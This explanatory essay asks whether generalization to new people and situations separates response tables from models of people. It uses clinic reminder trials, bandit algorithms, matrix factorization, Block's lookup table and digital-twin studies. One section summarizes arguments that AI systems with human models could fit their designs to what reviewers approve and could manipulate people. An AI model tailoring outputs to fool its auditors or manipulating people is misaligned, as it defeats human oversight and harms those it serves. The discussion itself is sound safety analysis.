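# Generalization to unseen people and situations as the line between response statistics and a human model

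## Reaction data, human models and why the difference matters

In AI research, a human model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people will judge, choose or do. Plenty of software learns from people's reactions, such as clicks, replies, purchases and ratings. Some of it keeps only running totals, while some predicts how a particular person will react to a particular thing, including things nobody has seen yet. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep advanced AI from doing harm, disagree about whether it should model people at all. Both sides assume that we can tell a model of people from a record of what people did, which is not easy. One possible test is generalization, meaning how well a system's predictions hold up for people and situations missing from the data it learned from.

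Suppose a clinic texts its patients one of three reminders a few days before each appointment and records who turns up. The plain text gives only the place, date and time. Of the other two, one adds that nine out of ten people attend, and the other adds that a missed appointment costs the health service about £160. The wordings come from *Stating Appointment Costs in SMS Reminders Reduces Missed Hospital Appointments* (Hallsworth, Berry and colleagues, 2015), which tested them and a fourth text on 10,111 appointments at a London hospital trust. A computer program assigned the texts at random.

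| Text | Appointments | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 2,566 | 11.1% |
| "9 out of 10 people attend" | 2,541 | 10.0% |
| "Not attending costs NHS £160 approx." | 2,445 | 8.4% |

Only the cost text beat the plain one by more than chance would explain. If a clinic stores these rates and sends everyone the cost text from then on, it is using response statistics, which are counts or averages of how people reacted to options they were shown. A response table stores these statistics in separate cells, one per option (or per option and patient group), and the data in one cell doesn't affect the others. A bandit algorithm, common in online marketing, updates such a table as responses come in and favors the option with the best results so far.

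Suppose the manager drafts a new text that asks patients to be fair to others who are waiting. The table has no cell for it. Hallsworth and colleagues were in much the same position before their second trial, in the spring of 2014, when they wrote three new texts to run against the £160 one. One of these replaced the figure with a general remark that not attending wastes NHS money. The researchers correctly predicted that it would work less well, because earlier studies had found that tailored messages attract more attention. Patients missed 9.9% of appointments after the general remark and 8.2% after the specific figure. The researchers had no prediction in either direction for the appeal to fairness, which did worst of the four, at 10.7%. The rates from the first trial could not have supplied their correct prediction, which came from a view about how people read messages.

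A different kind of system would make such guesses automatically. The clinic gives it a description of a patient the clinic has never seen, say a 34-year-old man with a cardiology appointment and one previous missed visit, and the wording of a text message the clinic has never sent. The system returns separate probabilities that he will attend, cancel or stay away. Such a system is a predictor, meaning any function that takes a description of a person and a situation and returns a probability for each reaction.

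Commercial systems include both kinds and many in between. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) places recommender systems, the programs that choose what a website shows each visitor, on a spectrum from simple popularity rankings to personalized models that predict what an individual will do. Nordqvist (2026), in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, describes a trial at the personalized end with about 330,000 customers. The bank used "digital twins", models meant to approximate how a customer might respond, to help personalize its offers. Response rates rose for two kinds of offer, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the AI, so the rise is weak evidence that the twins captured anything about the customers.

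### The case for doing without human models

Much safety research tries to get human values into a machine indirectly, by having it learn a model from what people say they want, what they do, or what they approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) used the term "human models" for all of these, and also for models that imitate other aspects of human thought or behavior. They urged the field to put more effort into systems that work well without human models inside them.

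Their main worry is that human models could make audits less reliable. They imagine developers who have built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, and want it to design a new city's mass transit. The developers first run it on invented city data and inspect the designs, which look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. On this account, whether the developers should go ahead depends on how the system produced the designs. If it knows about transit and nothing about people, the good appearance of a design is decent evidence that it is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good partly because it fits the reviewers, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one.

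Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an output that looks good to a human judge is more likely to actually be good if the system knows what is good than if it knows what looks good. They also describe this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgment meant to check them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose marks become a worse measure of understanding as they rise. The clinic's manager would have the same trouble vetting new texts by eye if the system that wrote them had learned what managers like.

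Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out the human model does not remove this problem entirely. When developers reject designs they can see are flawed, repair the system and run it again, they gradually select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, while a system with a human model can optimize against human judgment every time it runs.

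They also worry about manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people can more easily work out what mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to different behavior from the system. In their words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A system built to serve people's preferences has the information needed to work against them, and an error as small as a reversed sign in its objective could make it do so.

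These arguments rest on thought experiments, not measurements, and Kumar and Garrabrant say they do not intend them to be decisive. They also list the drawbacks of avoiding human models. It is unclear how to use a system well if it has no information about what people want. Some information about people gets in anyway. For example, a transit system exists for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it.

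An entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a similar proposal called a "behaviorist genie", an AI that would understand material objects and technology very well but model minds only within an approved, restricted class. The name refers to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who considered it disreputable to discuss the mind's inner details. The entry says such a design might need, among other things, a reliable way to detect when the AI is trying to model a human, including when it models something else that humans have partly shaped. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented under the entry that more urgent problems deserved attention first because the idea was unlikely to become relevant.

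### What a rule against human models would have to detect

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that human modeling is worth doing very well or not at all, and that anyone designing a safe AGI should therefore decide early whether to do it. That decision requires a way to tell whether a given system has a human model, which one of their own examples shows is difficult. They count as a human model a highly accurate machine-learning model that takes descriptions of outcomes and predicts whether people would approve. But a developer could train such a model on nothing more than descriptions paired with yes/no answers. It might get its accuracy from any regularity that links the two, without representing anything that a person believes or wants.

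The term "human model" has a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, it is any learned predictor of human judgments or behavior, whatever is inside it. The approval predictor qualifies. Even the clinic's table might, if somebody reads its 8.4% as a forecast for next month's patients, which is part of why the boundary is disputed. In the narrow sense, a human model has internal variables that play the roles of beliefs, desires or other mental states, and "model of minds" is a clearer name for it. A clinic system of this sort might have one variable for whether the patient remembers the appointment and another for how much the patient cares about keeping it.

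Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. They discuss whether language models have theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states. They think researchers disagree largely because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it computes those answers in the same way. A lookup table of products, for example, gives the same answers as multiplication but doesn't compute them in the same way. They also imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot, so the robot passes the test without recognizing itself.

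However, the narrow sense does not require a system to match the human computation. A system with variables that function as beliefs would still be a model of minds, even if it processed those variables in a way no person does.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that a machine with a theory of mind should be able to explain why people act as they do, as well as predict their actions. Pattern recognition cannot supply these reasons; Cuzzolin's examples include forecasting the path of someone's movement. Cuzzolin also expects a machine with a theory of mind to cope better with rare situations, for which there is little data. That would tie the narrow sense directly to generalization. But Cuzzolin leaves open how this would work, since a machine that builds its theories from observations has no obvious way to make up for having too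 few.

The worry about audits requires a human model only in the broad sense, because a system that predicts reviewers' approval well can fit its designs to that approval even without a notion of a mind. Kumar and Garrabrant phrase the worry about manipulation in terms of a *psychological* model. How far a bare predictor of reactions would also enable manipulation is a separate question.

The clinic's system was optimized only on reactions, meaning whether a given patient came after receiving a given text. Both a table and a neural network can serve that objective, so we can't tell from the objective alone whether training produced response statistics or a model of people.

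Inspecting the training data also does not settle whether a system has a human model. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Skladany proposes a legal ban on behavioral economics and neuroscience research in the data that AI companies train on, but concedes that an AI might discover human weaknesses by itself from the way people communicate. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest more cautiously that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They may well be right, but this does not help the clinic, whose attendance records are all data about people. A rule against human models would need a test that someone can run on the finished system.

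### Held-out data and three proposed marks

Any such test divides the data into training data, from which a system learns, and held-out data, which the developers use only to test it. What the test shows depends on which data they hold out. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) measured how much this choice can matter in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. They used recordings from smartphones carried by 30 people to train a program to recognize sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and climbing up and down stairs. The program erred about 2% of the time when they held out records at random, so that the same people appeared in training and testing. When they instead held out all the records from some people, it erred 27% of the time with data from two people and about 7% with data from all 30.

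Their explanation is that a program can recognize the person instead of what it is supposed to detect. They give an invented case with two healthy people, who walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program with nine records of the healthy person who walks at 0.4 will label the tenth correctly, since nobody else walks at that speed. But it has learned nothing about Parkinson's disease, and it does no better than chance on people whose records it has not seen. The clinic could be misled in the same way if it held out appointments when it should have held out patients, or held out patients when the manager's question was about a new text.

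Three main criteria could separate a human model from response statistics. One is transfer, which comes in two forms. New-person transfer is accurate prediction for people who are not in the training data, in situations that are. New-situation transfer is accurate prediction for messages, tasks or settings that are not in the training data, such as the clinic's appeal to fairness.

Another candidate is compositional structure, meaning that the system has parts that can vary separately and recombine, which lets it predict untried combinations. Suppose the clinic has sent the plain text both five days and one day ahead, but the cost text only five days ahead. A system with this structure can predict the effect of sending the cost text one day ahead.

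The remaining candidate is counterfactual accuracy, which means correctly predicting what the same person would have done on the same occasion had something been different. For example, a patient who received the plain text stayed at home. The clinic's records cannot show whether she would have come if the text had mentioned the £160, because she received only one text for that appointment.

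## What a table of winning messages contains

The clinic's response table, run by a bandit algorithm, is a clear negative case for these criteria because it makes good use of people's reactions without modeling anyone. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Testing the other machines to find the best one leaves fewer pulls for the machine that looks best so far. For the clinic, each text is a machine (researchers call it an "arm") and each attendance is a payout.

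Thompson sampling is one of the oldest solutions. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials that compare two treatments. Suppose the clinic invites patients to a voluntary health check, which far fewer people attend than a hospital appointment. It has sent each of three texts to 100 patients. For each text, the algorithm keeps a beta distribution, a curve over the possible attendance rates from 0 to 1 that is higher where a rate is more plausible. The curve starts as Beta(1,1), which is flat, so every rate is equally plausible. Each patient who comes adds one to the first number, and each who stays away adds one to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of both.

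| Text | Came | Stayed away | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | Beta(31, 71) | 0.30 |
| B | 45 | 55 | Beta(46, 56) | 0.45 |
| C | 38 | 62 | Beta(39, 63) | 0.38 |

For the next patient, the algorithm draws one random number from each curve and sends the text with the largest number. If the draws are 0.33 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.44 for C, it sends C, even though B has the better record. If the patient then stays away, C's curve becomes Beta(39, 64) and its mean falls from 0.382 to 0.379, while the curves for A and B stay the same. With the counts in the table, B has the largest draw about 84% of the time, C about 15% and A about 1%. These are also the probabilities, given the results so far, that each text is the best of the three.

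The random draws keep the algorithm from settling on one arm too early. Russo and colleagues compare it with a "greedy" algorithm, which always picks the arm with the highest mean. In their example, one arm has paid out 600 times in 1,000 tries, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third only twice in five. The greedy algorithm will probably play the first arm forever. Thompson sampling almost never plays the second arm, but it plays the third about 18% of the time because five tries are weak evidence that it is worse than the first.

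Mathematicians can also prove that the method works well. They measure a bandit algorithm by its regret, the expected number of successes lost compared with always playing the best arm. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the regret of Thompson sampling with K arms over T rounds grows no faster than a constant times √(KT ln T), so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. This holds whether the arms are drugs, banner ads or texts. The clinic can end up sending nearly everyone the best of its texts with a system that stores only two counts per text.

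### Replacing the texts with labels

To the algorithm, the wording of each message in the table is only a label for its counts. If the records used meaningless labels such as Q7 and K2 instead, while patients still received the real texts, the counts would stay the same. With the same random draws, the algorithm would then make the same choice for every patient. It would also make the same choices if the arms were slot machines with these payout rates.

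The clinic's table can't predict how well a new text will work. Suppose the manager adds a fourth text. Its curve starts at Beta(1,1), with a mean of 0.50, higher than that of any text the clinic has tried. The algorithm therefore has a better than even chance of sending it to the next patient. It would do the same with a blank message or one that gave the wrong address. The 0.50 is a useful reason to test the text, but it doesn't depend on what the text says.

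Opening a second clinic raises a similar problem. The manager can reuse the counts there only by assuming that the new patients resemble the old ones, and the table contains no evidence about that. The manager also can't learn from the table why message B won. B may have been shorter or friendlier, or it may have mentioned a deadline, and the record would be 45 out of 100 in each case.

Splitting the table by age group would make it more detailed, but it would still be a table of response rates. The clinic could look up a rate for a 34-year-old it had never seen, but this is a very weak form of generalization to new people, since everyone in his age group gets the same rate.

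### What a two-term regression adds

Suppose instead that the clinic tries a different set of texts. After a plain invitation, 30% of patients come. After one that sets a deadline for replying, 40% come, and after one that names the doctor, 38% do. Someone tags each text for whether it has a deadline and whether it names the doctor. The clinic then fits a regression, a formula that predicts attendance by adding up a contribution from each tag:

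attendance = 0.30 + 0.10 (if there is a deadline) + 0.08 (if the text names the doctor)

Nobody has sent a text with both. The formula predicts 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.48.

The formula and a table give identical answers for the three texts the clinic has sent, because three adjustable numbers can fit three rates exactly. They differ only on the fourth text, which the clinic hasn't sent. The formula has compositional structure and makes a prediction about this new situation, but it has only three numbers, and none of them represents anything in a patient's head.

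The prediction may be wrong, because the three rates contain no evidence that the two contributions add up. If a deadline and a doctor's name both work by attracting attention, adding one to a text that already has the other may help little. With enough tags, simple addition can also give an impossible rate above 1. Statisticians usually avoid this by adding on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of coming divided by the chance of not coming), which here gives 0.49 instead of 0.48. The clinic can test the prediction by sending the combined text, although 100 sends would leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

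The formula also depends on a person to notice which features the texts share and tag them. It doesn't use the tags' meaning, so it would still predict 0.48 if they were renamed "feature 1" and "feature 2". It has no term for the appeal to fairness from the hospital trial, so it can't predict how that text will do until someone adds a tag and collects some results. Systems that predict a message's success from its wording don't need these tags.

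### Features and bandits together

Bandit algorithms can use features too. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduces LinUCB, an algorithm for choosing which story to highlight on Yahoo's front page. Editors changed the pool of stories constantly and many visitors were new, so a table would have had many empty cells. LinUCB is a contextual bandit, which means it receives a description of the visitor and the available articles before each choice.

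The simpler version, which Li and colleagues call "disjoint", gives every article *a* its own list of weights, θₐ. If *x* is a list of numbers describing the visitor, the predicted chance of a click is *x*·θₐ, meaning each number times its weight, added up. The algorithm fits the weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights. Clicks on one article don't affect the weights of any other. The "hybrid" version adds a term that all the articles share:

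predicted chance of a click = *z*·β + *x*·θₐ

Here *z* describes the combination of visitor and article, and β is a single list of weights for the whole site. If sports fans click on one football story, β changes, and so does the prediction for the next football story. When a story is new, its own weights are zero, so its first predictions come entirely from β. The clinic's table would have given it the same 0.50 as any other new item.

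LinUCB explores by adding a confidence bonus to each prediction and picking the article with the highest total, rather than by random draws. This total is the "upper confidence bound" that "UCB" stands for. The bonus is larger when the algorithm has little data on similar visitors and articles. In the disjoint version it is α√(*x*ᵀA⁻¹*x*), where the matrix A summarizes the visitors who have already seen the article and α sets how much to explore. In the simplest case, where *x* is always 1, the bonus after *n* showings is α/√(*n* + 1), so it falls from α to α/10 after 99 showings.

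Li and colleagues tested several algorithms on a log of about 36 million events from one week in May 2009, in which Yahoo had chosen the articles at random. They replayed the log and counted an event only when the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had seen. Because Yahoo's choices were random, this gives a fair estimate of how the algorithm would have done live. They then repeated the test, letting the algorithms learn from only a fraction of the data. The table below gives the gain in clicks over a basic algorithm that shows the most popular article except for occasional random picks.

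| Algorithm | Gain with all the data | Gain with 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| One cell per article | 0% | 9.7% |
| One cell per article and visitor group | 11.6% | 13.3% |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| LinUCB, shared weights added | 8.4% | 20.1% |

With all the data, the table with a cell for each article and visitor group did about as well as LinUCB with separate weights, and better than the version with shared weights. The version with shared weights did clearly better than the others only when data were scarce. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may not mean much, but the overall pattern makes sense because generalization can add little when a cell already has plenty of data. A developer who tests only on popular articles could therefore easily miss the difference between a table and a system that generalizes.

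LinUCB's description of a visitor contained little psychology. Li and colleagues started with age, gender, location and categories of past browsing, and compressed these into six numbers. Five measured how closely the visitor matched each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was a constant.

### Filling gaps without descriptions

Matrix factorization generalizes without any descriptions of the people or items. It starts from a grid of ratings with a row for each person and a column for each item, most of it blank. It gives each person and each item a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a person's list by an item's list comes close to the known rating. The same multiplication then predicts the missing ratings. The method became prominent through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell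 and Volinsky, 2009) reports that the competition showed it to be better than older techniques that compare each user or product with its nearest neighbors.

Suppose patients score the clinic's texts for helpfulness. Ben gives A a 1, B a 2 and C a 2. Ana gives A a 2 and B a 4, and has not seen C. These scores can be described with one number per patient and one per text. Ben gets 1, Ana gets 2, and texts A, B and C get 1, 2 and 2. Multiplying the patient's number by the text's number reproduces all five known scores and predicts that Ana will give C a 4. In real systems, the method infers these numbers, or "factors", automatically from users' feedback, as Koren and Bell explain, so nobody has to say what the numbers mean.

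The label test replaces every name and text with a random code and checks whether the predictions change. They stay the same for every table, but also for some systems that are not tables, such as matrix factorization. Matrix factorization ignores what the texts say, but it uses Ben's score for text C when making a prediction for Ana. It can therefore predict the result of pairing a person with a text even if nobody has tried that pairing.

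However, a new patient who has rated nothing has no numbers to multiply, and neither does a new text. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and every remedy brings in information from outside the grid of reactions. Collective matrix factorization, the subject of *Cold-start recommendations in Collective Matrix Factorization* (2018), factorizes a second grid of attributes, such as users' ages, along with the ratings, and makes the two grids share their hidden factors. The system can then estimate a new user's factors from attributes alone. The survey *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) traces the field from such content features to the general knowledge in language models.

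Even a very simple model, such as a formula with two terms or one number per person, can therefore generalize to some new cases. That is not enough to make it a human model in the narrow sense, since the clinic's regression generalizes without modeling minds.

### A table large enough for everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table that never runs out of answers. He was arguing against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. This idea grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

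Block points out that the number of conversations two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list, and when the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It has a sensible reply ready for everything the judge might type. Yet Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the credit for any clever pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

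Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. If Block is right, no finite set of behavioral tests, including tests on held-out data, can logically guarantee that a system has the right internals, because a big enough table could contain all the right answers. A clinic table that listed a correct attendance rate for every kind of patient and every possible text would pass any test of transfer to new situations that the manager could devise.

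*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) still uses this argument, claiming that language models cannot be conscious because they are much closer than brains to lookup tables with the same inputs and outputs. The paper gives great weight to the fact that deployed models do not keep learning. Whether a system keeps learning may matter for consciousness, but it doesn't help to identify a human model, because the clinic's bandit updates after every patient and is still a table.

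The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block roughly estimates 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair defense of a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, but it is much less help to someone who wants to know what is inside an actual system.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle and asks what passing the test would show in practice. First, a random sample of tests is evidence about all the tests the judge could have chosen. If a system handles fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing well on more than three quarters of a random sample is about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100 and about 1 in 10^27 for a sample of 1,000. Second, a machine that has memorized its replies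 needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber generously assumes that the universe can hold 10^200 bits. At about one bit per character of English, a table of that size can only cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened this to about 27 seconds by allowing for the time signals take to cross such a large memory. A machine one mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimeter could not last six seconds.

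A table of reactions becomes hard to fill long before it becomes hard to store. Block assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word English sentences. To send each one 100 times, as it did with texts A, B and C, the clinic would have to send about 12 million texts to every person alive. It could fill the table only with numbers from something that already predicts how people react.

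McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, raises a similar difficulty for Block. If actors fill the table by imagining every conversation, the table is a recording of their mental states. But a program might instead generate the table from a computational model of a mind. McDermott argues that such a table is only an optimized version of the model, and that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the model. This is harder to accept than the point about size, because it means crediting a list of stored answers with a mind. But it undermines Block's confidence that a table which answered everything would have to be trivial.

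Doing well on many unseen cases is therefore strong evidence that a real system is not a table, but much weaker evidence about what it is instead. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether another argument shows that passing the Turing test is not enough for intelligence.

The evidence also depends on who picks the test cases. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the system's builders have prepared for. The clinic's manager could stage one by accident if every new text in the test were another mixture of deadlines and doctors' names. The two-term regression might pass such a test easily.

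## Predicting people the system has never met

A test on new patients can be just as easy to pass. Suppose 80% of the clinic's last 1,000 patients kept their appointments, and a system stores only that number. It predicts that 80% of the next 1,000 will keep theirs. If the new patients come from the same population, the prediction will usually be right to within about 3.5 percentage points, because the two groups differ only by chance. If the system predicts that every new patient will come, it will be right about 80% of the time. The old average is enough for both predictions, so the system needs no information about the new patients.

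To make different predictions for different strangers, a system needs information about the groups they belong to or their past behavior. The clinic might know a new patient's age, for example, or have a record of his past appointments, and simple arithmetic can use both kinds of information to make a prediction.

### Partial pooling

Suppose patients under 30 keep 70% of their appointments. When a 24-year-old registers, the clinic's best guess for him is 70%. He then misses his first two appointments. His own rate is now 0%, but two appointments are weak evidence that he will never come. Statisticians handle this with partial pooling, which pulls an individual's rate toward the rate for the group:

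estimate = (n × own rate + k × group rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of appointments he has had, and k sets how much the group counts. The more alike the members of the group are, the larger k should be. The clinic can estimate k from how much its patients' attendance rates differ beyond what chance would produce. If k is 10, the estimate after two missed appointments is (2 × 0 + 10 × 0.70) / 12, or 58%. The group matters less as his record grows:

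| Appointments so far | Kept | Own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 70% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 58% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 45% |
| 40 | 8 | 20% | 30% |

This is the same calculation the bandit algorithm used for texts, except that the curve starts at Beta(7,3) instead of the flat Beta(1,1). The formula contains nothing about forgetfulness, fear of doctors or any other reason for staying away. It would work equally well for predicting how often a particular bus will be late, given the records of other buses on the route.

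Partial pooling in this form needs earlier results for the same behavior. Predicting someone's answer to one question from their answers to different questions is harder, because the system needs some link between the questions. An understanding of people could supply that link, but so could a regression fitted to data from other people who answered all the questions.

### The Columbia digital twins

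Researchers at Columbia University tested this kind of prediction with digital twins. Each twin was a language model given one person's records in its prompt and told to answer as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the survey that supplied the records. In four rounds, 2,058 people in the United States answered 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, among other things. This took them 2.4 hours on average.

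Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular article. Each person's twin, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. *Science Advances* published the results in 2026.

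Peng and colleagues scored the twins mainly on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six, so its accuracy is 0.833. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's is calculated across people for each outcome. It is high when people who answer higher than others have twins that also answer higher than other twins.

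| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1 alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. Most of that improvement came from GPT-4.1's general knowledge of how people respond, without any personal data. Adding the full record raised accuracy by 0.014, and its lead of 0.002 over the demographic facts was not statistically significant.

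The full record helped more with correlation, but 0.197 is still low. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of answers that the other can account for, which here is about 4%. (GPT-4.1 alone scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.)

### How accuracy can be high when correlation is low

Suppose five patients rate one of the clinic's texts for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. One system predicts 4 for everybody. Its average error is 0.4 of a step, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.4/6, or 0.93. But its predictions don't vary between patients, and Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero in that case. Another system predicts 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. Each prediction is two steps too high, so its accuracy is only 0.67, but its correlation is 1.

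Accuracy depends heavily on whether a system has the usual answer right, so scoring well is easy when most people answer alike. Correlation ignores the general level of the answers and depends only on the differences between people. One of the Columbia studies asked how much people felt they lacked control. Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

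A clinic that wants to know how many patients will come needs a system that predicts the overall attendance rate correctly. If it can telephone only 50 patients, it needs to know which ones are most likely to stay away, and a system with high accuracy but no correlation is useless for that.

### Whether the twins shrink too much

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues give an explanation similar to partial pooling. The language model starts with a general prediction of how anyone would answer, and the personal record should move the twin away from it, but they conclude that the record moves it too little. On average, a twin's answer was 0.175 of the scale away from the answer GPT-4.1 gave without personal data, and 0.252 away from the real person's answer.

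These figures are weaker evidence of a fault than they seem, because good predictions usually vary less than the things they predict, as partial-pooling estimates do. If the best available information correlates only 0.2 with people's answers, the linear prediction with the smallest squared error varies only a fifth as much as the answers do, and is usually closer to the average answer than to the person's own. But low variation is a serious fault if a researcher wants a set of twins to stand in for a survey sample, where the spread of opinion matters.

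*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on predicting both individuals and whole distributions of responses, and found that models good at one were not always good at the other. General-purpose models predicted the population's mean more accurately but understated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioral data preserved more of this variation but often did worse on individuals.

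Peng and colleagues also checked whether the low correlations were due to the language model or to the records. They gave the same records to XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost needs existing responses to a question before it can predict new ones, so for each outcome they trained it on some participants' responses and tested it on the others'. Even with 650 people in the training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The records probably contain limited information about these outcomes, at least in a form that XGBoost can extract.

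The twins had no responses to the new questions, yet their correlation matched that of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, and their accuracy matched that of one trained on about 75. GPT-4.1 therefore supplied a useful link between old answers and new questions, even though the predictions were poor.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. On 183 held-out questions, the twins' best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation was 0.590. The accuracy is only slightly higher than in the Columbia studies, but the correlation is about three times as high. One likely reason is that the held-out questions came from the same panel as the twins' data, so many may have been closely related to questions the person had already answered.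 Letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation but not the accuracy.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Much of the interest in digital twins goes back to *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their life story and their views on current issues. A language model then received each person's transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The main test was 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior.

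People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues had participants retake the survey two weeks later. Participants matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, and the simulations matched them 69% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for simulations that had only demographic facts.

This test-retest ceiling is a sensible yardstick, but a system can exceed it. Suppose someone answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, more or less at random. Two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a system that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

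A high normalized accuracy also doesn't show that a system has learned much about the individual. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations and adding simpler methods for comparison. They also removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The last column below shows how much of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency each method closes.

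| Method | Matches the person's answer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.6% | 66% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

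Giving everyone the most common answer yields a normalized accuracy of about 0.75 (59.3 divided by 79.5). Demographic facts add almost nothing, but the interviews add a good deal, so the simulations use information about the particular person.

Some of that information is easy to use. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews directly state the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions, even with near-duplicates removed, and give grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. That inference requires general knowledge about students and jobs, but little insight into the student's mind.

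The simulations did worse on five economic games, in which participants decided how much real money to share or risk. Their average errors were between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, so the interviews and surveys did not make the predictions more accurate. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions, so more accurate predictions were possible.

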